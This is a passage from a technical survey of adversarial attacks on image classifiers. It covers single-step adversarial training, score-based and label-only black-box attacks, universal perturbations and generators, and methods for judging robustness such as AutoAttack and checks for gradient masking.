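Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with earlier single-step methods without retuning any of them for each dataset. N-FGSM uses larger random starts, and AAER penalises adversarial images with a lower loss than the clean ones. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's 2020 ensemble of attacks. PathMNIST contains medical images, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

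| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 1.9% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

Methods that avoid catastrophic overfitting on standard benchmarks can therefore still collapse on other data. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. Adjusting the step size mattered most for SORA, whose accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without it.

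*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack. On this account, the network responds to the single-step change as it would to a planted patch and makes little use of the image's useful features. This is close to label leaking and would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. This explanation does not cover every single-step failure, since the 2016 ImageNet network had masked gradients without label leaking.

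Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, instead tracked the network's weights, saving them every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, along with a running average of past weights. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Each update contributed only 0.05% to the average, so after 100 batches about 95% of the average still came from weights from before those batches.

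Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' account of two solutions with a similar training loss, and shows that a network can pass from one to the other without the loss rising much. It explains why training does not correct the collapse, but not why the weights move in that direction.

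The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. These resets do not fix plain FGSM training. One run with no limit on resets needed 68 in 100 epochs. Pan therefore combined the resets with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. This method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with them.

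Pan calculates that four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The results are also sensitive to the threshold. On the one run that needed resets, final accuracy was 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points and 7.9% with a threshold of 10 points.

### Whether one step is now enough

Single-step training has long been sufficient at small budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they tested, including plain FGSM, performed almost equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, they saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

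At 8/255, the best single-step methods now match a strong version of PGD training on three benchmarks. Pan compared 20 single-step and related fast methods with PGD under common settings, and the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for some of them. LIET is a 2025 method designed to eliminate label information. Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights as the final network.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
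|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the network from the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD. Several single-step methods beat ordinary PGD training, but the last row is the fairer comparison because weight averaging alone raises PGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points. Pan's method matches that row on CIFAR-10 and is slightly better on the other two datasets. It trains in 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD.

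Pan's method has extra loss terms that the PGD baseline lacks, and the same terms might improve PGD training too, so the result does not mean that one gradient is as good as several when everything else is equal. The method also uses ten-step PGD after every epoch to check for a collapse, although only on 1,000 images.

The evidence is weaker at larger budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.2% robust accuracy for FGSM with a random start and early stopping, and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. GradAlign narrowed the gap in 2020 but did not close it. Pan's comparison and the main SORA experiments both use 8/255, so they do not show whether the newer methods would close it at 16/255.

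## From 2017: attacks by queries and by trained generators

An attacker who cannot read a classifier's gradients and has no surrogate that transfers well can still send the classifier images and study its outputs. Researchers call such an attack score-based if the outputs include probabilities or logits, and decision-based if they include only the predicted label. Almost all of these attacks are iterative, so researchers compare them by the number of queries per image. For five score-based attacks on one ImageNet network, forcing a chosen class took roughly 10 to 26 times as many queries on average as causing any error.

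### Estimating a gradient from scores

The most direct score-based method estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises a value by a small amount δ and queries the classifier, then lowers it by δ and queries again. If e_i is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x+\delta e_i) - J(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

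Estimating a single gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. ZOO, a 2017 attack that combined such estimates with the Carlini-Wagner attack, averaged more than 2 million queries per ImageNet image, according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019).

Bhagoji, He and colleagues saved queries in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* by changing a random group of pixel values together and giving the whole group the same estimated slope. They used the estimates in FGSM and its iterative version, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The non-targeted single-step attack fooled the networks on close to 90% of images with 200 to 800 queries per image. The iterative attack succeeded on close to 100% of images, in both its targeted and non-targeted forms, with around 8,000 queries per image.

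This is one of the few single-step attacks that use queries. Although it changes the image only once, it needs hundreds of queries to choose the direction of that change. An estimate from far fewer queries is too rough for a single step. When Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the slope along just one random direction, which takes two queries, a single step did not reliably fool the network.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used rough estimates for many steps instead. They added random noise patterns u_i to the image, subtracted the same patterns, and compared the target's probability each time:

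$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[p_t(x+\sigma u_i) - p_t(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here σ sets the noise strength. Patterns that raise the target's probability are added to g, and those that lower it are subtracted. The attacker then takes a PGD step along the signs of g and draws new patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception v3 with random targets and an L∞ budget of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied how much of the classifier's output the attacker could see:

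| Output | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the price they quote for one commercial service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, these medians would cost about $28, $119 and $6,500.

If the classifier returns only its top label and that label's score, the attacker's goal determines where the attack can start. A non-targeted attacker can start from the clean photograph, because the classifier returns the true class's score, which the attacker wants to lower. A targeted attacker who started there would not see the target class's score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target class and gradually brought it within the allowed distance of the original photograph, keeping the target as the top label so that its score stayed visible.

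### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. Its L∞ attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by ε. At each iteration it picks a random square and moves every pixel value inside to the upper or lower limit of the budget, chosen at random for each colour channel. It keeps the change if the loss improves. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares on a 224-by-224 image shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3.

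The stripes alone are sometimes enough to fool the classifier. On a version of VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so at least half the successful attacks ended before the search began. These attacks are hard to call either single-step or iterative because they used no gradient and needed only one attempt.

For non-targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues minimise the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. For targeted attacks, they first minimised the highest other logit minus the target's, but this took more queries than necessary. They suspect that the class with the highest other logit keeps switching among ImageNet's many classes, so later changes to the image undo earlier ones. They therefore switched to cross-entropy for the target class, which takes every class into account.

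They also compared their attack with earlier ones on Inception v3, again with ε = 0.05. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. The Parsimonious attack changes blocks on a progressively finer grid. Bandits, from *Prior Convictions* (2018), estimates gradients using information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. DFO-CMA uses an evolutionary search.

| Attack | Non-targeted, mean (median) queries | Targeted, mean (median) queries | Ratio of means |
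|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 197 (24) | 4,584 (2,859) | 23 |
| SignHunter | 471 (95) | 8,814 (5,481) | 19 |
| DFO-CMA | 630 (259) | 6,662 (4,692) | 11 |
| Parsimonious | 722 (237) | 7,184 (5,116) | 10 |
| Bandits | 957 (218) | 25,341 (18,053) | 26 |

The figures cover only successful attacks, with a limit of 10,000 queries for non-targeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The lower limit excludes some difficult images, but this barely affects Square Attack, which failed on 0.3% of images in non-targeted attacks and none in targeted attacks. Its median query count was 119 times as high for targeted attacks as for non-targeted ones, a much larger increase than in its mean, because many non-targeted attacks succeeded almost immediately.

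### When the attacker sees only the label

A label does not change until the image crosses a boundary, so small changes to a correctly classified photograph usually reveal nothing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by working backwards. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has an acceptable wrong label, however different it looks, and brings it closer to the original. Each iteration has four parts:

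1. Move the image in a random direction, then adjust it so that its distance from the original stays the same.
2. Query the classifier, and undo the move if the label no longer meets the goal.
3. If the label still meets the goal, move the image slightly towards the original and query again. Keep this move only if the label is still acceptable.
4. Adjust the step sizes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep an acceptable label. If far fewer do, the sideways steps are too long.

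The attack ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to nothing.

A non-targeted attacker can start from noise, drawing every pixel value at random and trying again if the classifier gives the true label. In a targeted attack with 1,000 classes, the classifier would rarely assign noise to the target class, so the attacker needs to start from a picture that it already assigns to that class. Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the Dalmatian, but the network still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

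The label check is also stricter for a targeted attack, which must keep the image in the target class throughout, while a non-targeted attack may move it from one wrong class to another. As a result, targeted attacks ended with larger changes to the image. Converted to L2 distance, the median targeted change was 1.3 times the non-targeted one on MNIST, 2.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 times on an ImageNet network. Carlini and Wagner's ratios for a random target, measured with full access to the gradients, were 1.3, 1.9 and 3.

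Running the non-targeted attack to the end took 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, needed far fewer because they also learned from the moves that failed. At a point x on the boundary, their attack tests B small random moves u_b and estimates which way leads further into the wrong class:

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

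The value of φ is 1 if the label meets the goal and −1 if it does not. The attack steps along v, then uses a binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original. B starts at 100 and increases as the attack proceeds, which makes the later estimates more accurate. Non-targeted runs start by mixing noise into the photograph until the label changes, and targeted runs start from a random picture of the target class. One passage of the paper mistakenly swaps the two starting points.

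The table gives the median L2 distance from the original after a fixed number of queries, for ResNet classifiers.

| Data | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | Non-targeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, the non-targeted attack produced images closer to the originals after 1,000 queries than the targeted attack did after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, the targeted distance fell from 4.5 to 1.6 times the non-targeted distance as the number of queries grew, ending close to Carlini and Wagner's ratio. Much of the early gap therefore probably comes from the targeted attack starting further away, and the rest from the chosen class being harder to reach. The ImageNet ratio was still 13 after 20,000 queries,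 but the attack had not converged by 25,000. Chen and colleagues add that an arbitrary starting image can leave a targeted attack stuck in a poor local minimum.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, biased the Boundary Attack's search towards smooth noise patterns, areas where the current image differs most from the original, and the direction of a surrogate's gradient. These changes raised its targeted success rate on Inception v3 from 33% to 85% with a limit of 15,000 queries. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues had no successes within that limit.

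Decision-based attacks still need more queries than score-based ones, but hiding or distorting the scores does not stop them. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose multiplying all the logits by a random factor before computing the probabilities. This misleads score-based attacks by changing the scores, but keeps the top label the same, so accuracy is unaffected. They acknowledge that the defence does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels.

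### Non-targeted searches that choose a target

A non-targeted search can waste queries by favouring one wrong class and then another. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this class drift. It happens when the attack only lowers the true class's probability, which can spread over many other classes without any of them taking the lead. Their remedy, published in May 2026, has three steps:

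1. Run the non-targeted attack for T iterations.
2. Find the wrong class with the highest probability, and make it the target.
3. Continue as a targeted attack until the classifier makes any error or the attack reaches its limit.

The goal remains non-targeted, since any wrong label counts as a success. Another version waits to switch until the same class has led for several accepted changes in a row, but this had no measurable advantage. Switching after anywhere from 5 to 500 iterations worked about equally well, so Tariolle and Yger recommend a fixed, early switch.

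The tests used 100 ImageNet images and five ordinary classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The classifiers were AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. SimBA, one of the three attacks, tries one simple pattern at a time and keeps those that lower the true class's probability. Square Attack was run with cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. The iteration counts are averages over all five classifiers, with failed attacks counted at the full limit.

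| Attack | Success on ResNet-50, before and after | Iterations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% → 70% | 5,426 → 5,164 |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% → 94% | 1,076 → 759 |
| Bandits | 25% → 24% | 3,254 → 3,374 |

Choosing a target reduced Square Attack's queries by about 29%, the same as its reduction in iterations, because each iteration uses one query. Most of the reduction came from attacks that would otherwise have failed. For SimBA, which averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, choosing a target reduced iterations by only 5%. There was little to gain on classifiers that were easier to attack.

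With a random target, success on ResNet-50 dropped to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, well below the ordinary non-targeted rates. When the target was the class ranked second on the clean image, SimBA succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 80% when the target was chosen during the attack. Lee and Chandrakasan had already found the second-ranked class to be a good target for white-box attacks, so the main benefit seems to come from having a sensible target rather than from choosing it during the attack.

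Choosing a target did not help Bandits, whose gradient estimates already give it a consistent direction. Choosing one also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks. On one of them, about 40 of the 50 images were either misclassified within 100 iterations or still classified correctly at the limit, which left few that a target could help with.

Switching to a target also did not help Square Attack with its usual margin loss, which always tracks the highest-scoring wrong class. In a longer test on ResNet-50, Square Attack with that loss succeeded on 98.7% of images, whether or not it switched. With cross-entropy loss, switching raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0%. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss therefore gives the same benefit without switching to a target.

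Tariolle and Yger argue that margin loss is not always an option because it needs logits. But an attacker who receives probabilities can compute the margin exactly, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits:

$$\log p_y - \log p_k = z_y - z_k$$

SimBA could probably use margin loss too, but Tariolle and Yger tested that loss only with Square Attack. Until someone tests it with SimBA, the case for their method is strongest for attackers whose existing code has a fixed loss.

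### Success rates in October 2026

Recent attacks cause errors very reliably but still produce a chosen label much less reliably. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin coloured rectangles that look like scratches on the image. Its score-based attack tries 25 random strokes at a time and adds the best one, until the strokes cover a set area. It then tries to replace existing strokes with better ones. The non-targeted version lowers the original class's probability, and the targeted version raises the target class's probability.

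The table gives results on 500 ImageNet images with a nominal area of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries. Failed attacks count as 10,000 queries in the averages.

| Network | Non-targeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 176 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% | 5,684 |

These averages understate how many queries it takes to reach a chosen class, because so many targeted attacks ran out of queries. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, IMPACT, an earlier method that evolves irregular patches, did better than STROKE, reaching 57.8%.

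These rates are not comparable with Square Attack's, since STROKE makes visible marks on a small area while Square Attack changes the whole image faintly. Stroke length also differed between the two goals, at 24 pixels for non-targeted attacks and 6 for targeted ones. The 2% limit applies to the average over a batch, so individual images can exceed it.

### Universal perturbations and generators

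A universal perturbation, which is the same change for every image, is also hard to label as either single-step or iterative. The attacker computes it iteratively on a sample of images, but then adds it to any new image without computing another gradient or sending a query. *You Only Query Once* (2021) shows how to compute the perturbation using only queries. The attacker adds the current perturbation to a batch of images, with small test patterns on top, and estimates a gradient from the changes in the loss. The attacker then updates the perturbation and brings it back within the L∞ budget. Using batches spreads the queries over many images, so the classifier does not receive a long series of near-identical pictures.

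The preparation can be for a targeted or a non-targeted attack. The universal perturbations described earlier, which caused toy poodles to be classified as Maltese dogs, were targeted, but they worked for a whole class of photographs.

A generator is a neural network that takes a clean photograph and produces an adversarial one, with a different change for each image. To train it, the attacker runs it on many photographs, measures the classifier's loss on the results, and adjusts the generator's weights over many gradient steps. After training, each adversarial image takes one forward pass through the generator and no gradient, which is why Suya, Suri and colleagues contrast generators with iterative attacks in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks. Training can use a surrogate model, and Brendel and colleagues also list a generator among the attacks that rely on the target model's scores.

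For generators, the goal mainly affects how much training the attacker must do beforehand. A non-targeted attack needs only one generator. A targeted attacker can train a separate generator for each target class, which would take 1,000 generators to cover ImageNet. Suya and colleagues also describe class-conditional generators, which receive the target class as an extra input, so many classes can share one round of training.

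### Counting preparation and per-image cost separately

Neither "single-step" nor "iterative" describes these costs well. One solution, offered here as a suggestion and not taken from any of the works cited, is to report two numbers: the preparation cost P, paid once, and the cost c of each further image. Attacking N images then costs

$$C(N) = P + Nc$$

| Attack | Preparation | Each further image |
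|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | One gradient |
| PGD with k steps | None | k gradients |
| Square Attack | None | Tens to thousands of queries |
| Transfer attack | Obtaining or training a surrogate | One or more gradients on the surrogate |
| Universal perturbation | Many gradients or queries | One addition |
| Generator | Training the generator | One forward pass |

Suppose a generator takes a million gradients to train, while a 40-step PGD attack takes 40 gradients per image. If a forward pass through the generator takes almost no computation, the generator requires less computation overall after 25,000 images. With a separate generator for each of ten target classes, that threshold rises to 250,000. An attacker with a single photograph should choose PGD, while one who wants to disrupt a busy service might choose the generator.

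Comparisons often leave out some of the computation or time an attack needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that low query counts for attacks with surrogates don't include the computation needed to train the surrogates. Suya and colleagues object to comparing transfer attacks at equal numbers of iterations, because an attacker cares about time, and a faster attack can run more iterations in the same time and succeed more often.

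Queries and local computation should also be counted separately, because a defender can limit only the queries. A cap of 1,000 queries would stop most targeted Square Attacks on Inception v3, but it would not affect a universal perturbation that the attacker had already computed on a surrogate.

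## From 2018: which attacks a robustness evaluation should use

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier. In 2018, the developers of one ImageNet defence reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, and within months other researchers attacked a released version and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. The standard evaluation now counts any wrong label as an error, but uses many targeted attacks, several losses and automatic step sizes to find errors.

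### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* proposed an addition to adversarial training. Normally the network learns that a clean image x and its adversarial version x′ have the same label, but not that they are two versions of one picture. Logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference between their logits. For a batch of m images, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x'_i)\big\|_2^2$$

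where λ sets its strength. At ε = 16/255, an Inception v3 trained this way classified 27.9% of attacked ImageNet images correctly. PGD adversarial training without the penalty gave 3.9%, and the single-step training of 2016 gave 1.5%. The developers tried eight kinds of attack and reported the lowest accuracy. Every attack aimed at either a random class or the least likely one. None took more than 10 steps, and no step was larger than 2/255, so a pixel value needed at least eight steps in the same direction to reach the limit.

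Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that the method's developers had released. Using the developers' evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets, the network predicted the target class for 98.6% of images and the correct class for 0.6%. With a non-targeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

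The choice of goal therefore changed accuracy by only half a percentage point once the attack ran long enough. An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, but attacks on it converged in fewer steps. The logit-paired network's loss was lower and bumpier around some test images, which slows an attack that follows the gradient.

The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% does not cleanly measure the effect of extra steps. The developers acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran weak and strong attacks on the same networks, which is a better test. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 16/255 under PGD with random targets. The 10-step attack moved pixel values by 2 levels per step, and the 400-step attacks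 by 4.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logit pairing, released network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released network looked like the most robust of the four under the short attack, but under the strongest attack its accuracy was less than a quarter of the adversarially trained networks' accuracy. A weak attack can therefore lead to the wrong ranking of defences, as well as making them all look more robust than they are.

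Logit pairing did help somewhat on Tiny ImageNet, where adding the penalty raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5% when half of each training batch was adversarial. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains were real robustness or came from a loss that was harder for attacks to search.

Restarts mattered even more for logit squeezing, a cheaper variant that penalises large logits and needs no adversarial images. On MNIST, a network trained this way had 70.6% accuracy under a standard 40-step attack, 39.0% under 200 larger steps, and 5.0% when the researchers repeated the longer attack from 10,000 random starting points. If a single start finds an error with probability q, then R independent starts find at least one with probability

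$$1-(1-q)^R$$

For q = 0.001, this probability is about 10% with 100 starts and almost 100% with 10,000. An evaluation with only a few restarts would usually count such an image as robust.

### Random targets or any error

The developers of logit pairing used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, to avoid counting confusions between similar dog breeds as successes for the attacker. They were following *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which had recommended this for judging attacks. Engstrom and colleagues objected that the recommendation does not apply to showing that a defence is secure, because resisting random targets is a weaker claim than resisting any error.

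Targeted and non-targeted success rates can differ greatly when there are 1,000 classes. Suppose that, for every image, an attacker could make a network predict only 5 of the 999 wrong classes. An ideal non-targeted attack would always succeed, while an ideal targeted attack with a randomly chosen target would succeed on about one image in 200.

The reported measure also does not fit the argument about dog breeds. The 27.9% is the share of images that kept their correct label, so a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman still counted as an error. If only the attacker's chosen class mattered, the natural measure would have been how often the attack produced that class. The developers in effect measured non-targeted robustness using targeted attacks.

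They also trained the network on targeted images. Engstrom and colleagues criticised this choice because such images do not maximise the loss for the true class. Mosbach and colleagues later confirmed that training on non-targeted PGD images gave higher accuracy under attack.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A low success rate can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is not working. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven appeared robust because their design masked gradients. Some used operations without a useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others added randomness, so each gradient was different, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

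The researchers found a way around each obstacle. For an operation without a useful gradient, they ran the image through the real defence but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For long computations, they searched over a different variable whose gradient was stable. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training, one of the two defences without these obstacles, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

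The same paper lists warning signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues turned them into checks for anyone evaluating a defence:

| What should happen | What it indicates if it does not |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks succeed more often than single-step attacks | The iterative attack is stuck at a local peak in the loss or contains a mistake |
| Doubling the number of steps leaves the success rate unchanged | The attack stopped too early, so measured accuracy is too high |
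| A larger budget raises the success rate | The attack is probably flawed |
| With an unlimited budget, the attack always succeeds | The attack is not working properly |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | The gradients are misleading |
| Random sampling finds no errors that gradient attacks missed | The gradient attack needs improvement |

If an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attacker's loss after each step for one image. The loss should improve at almost every step, and if it does not, a smaller step size may help. Extra steps should never make an attack worse if it keeps the best image found so far, and with enough steps the attack should stop improving. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacking one defence took a million. Doubling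 the steps would probably have revealed the problem with the released logit-pairing network, since going from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy.

An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it can replace the image with one from another class. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* reports 84.8% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 86.6% under DeepFool, but neither attack has such a limit, so accuracy should have been close to zero. The defence trains on two copies of each image, one with an extra label that the finished classifier merges with the true one. According to the paper, this makes attacks that look for the smallest change settle on the original image. The high accuracy therefore shows that these attacks stopped at the wrong image, and it is not evidence that the network has no adversarial images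 nearby.

Passing one check does not rule out gradient masking. Iterative attacks did far better than single-step ones against the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step images, so it passes the first check. Another check revealed its masked gradients, because single-step images made on a different network caused more errors than those made on the network itself. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. They consider it more important to design an attack for the particular defence, since standard attacks and their settings come from tests on older defences.

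### Trying each class in turn

Carlini and colleagues also recommend running both targeted and non-targeted attacks, even when any error counts as a success. Many non-targeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the score of another class, and the two can lead to different images. In the two-pixel example from 2016, only the targeted attack finds the error.

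Gowal and colleagues built an evaluation method, MultiTargeted, on this idea. It runs PGD once for each wrong class t, maximising the difference between that class's logit and the true class's. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the goal is still non-targeted. The justification is that the order of two maximisations does not matter:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{t\neq y}\,\big(z_t-z_y\big)\;=\;\max_{t\neq y}\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\,\big(z_t-z_y\big)$$

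The left side is a non-targeted search that maximises the lead of the highest wrong class. The right side is the best result from K−1 targeted searches. Both give the same answer if every search finds its true maximum, but the targeted searches are often easier. If the logits are linear within the budget, each difference z_t − z_y has a constant slope and therefore no local peaks. The maximum of several such differences can have several peaks, and a non-targeted search can get stuck on the wrong one, as Gowal and colleagues show with an image that is a single number. They also prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack if the network is linear around the image.

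An ordinary non-targeted search is most likely to fail on classifiers that have few errors left to find. In an experiment on random linear classifiers with three classes, a search with two random starts always succeeded when the attacker could reach both wrong classes, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when the attacker could reach only one.

Deep networks are not linear, but adversarial training tends to make them closer to linear around the training images. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, PGD with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05% with the same number of gradients. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. These gains are small, but Gowal and colleagues had tuned ordinary PGD for each network and used fixed settings for MultiTargeted.

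On MNIST, however, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. The network was far from linear near the images, so extra random starts helped more than extra targets.

With 1,000 classes, trying every target would take 999 searches per image. MultiTargeted can instead target only the highest-scoring wrong classes. On three ImageNet networks, two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

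One of those networks had extra denoising layers and had done better than an otherwise similar network in tests with random targets. It also looked more robust under ordinary non-targeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues think an attacker could push the denoising network into fewer wrong classes, which would make its errors harder for an ordinary search to find but no less serious.

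### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate a defence badly, often because they had to choose the attack's settings themselves. AutoAttack removes those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings, and it counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

| Part | Search | Loss | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
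| APGD-CE | Non-targeted | Cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD-T | Targeted | Targeted difference of logits ratio | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
| FAB-T | Targeted | None; looks for the smallest change | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Non-targeted | Margin | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

An image on which every attack fails therefore goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

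**Automatic step sizes.** Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. It checks its progress at fixed checkpoints, which are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size was not changed there. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

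For example, the step size stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. Large early steps explore the allowed range, and smaller later ones refine the best result. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

**A loss that ignores the scale of the logits.** Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every answer unchanged but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. For the cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the new logits would be 200, 100 and 0, and every weight in the gradient would be smaller than 10⁻⁴³. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

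$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third-highest. The photograph has a DLR of −0.5 with either set of logits. The loss is positive when the classifier misclassifies the image.

The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's and changes the denominator:

$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

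With the original denominator, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target class ranked third. Small changes to the image would not affect the loss, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

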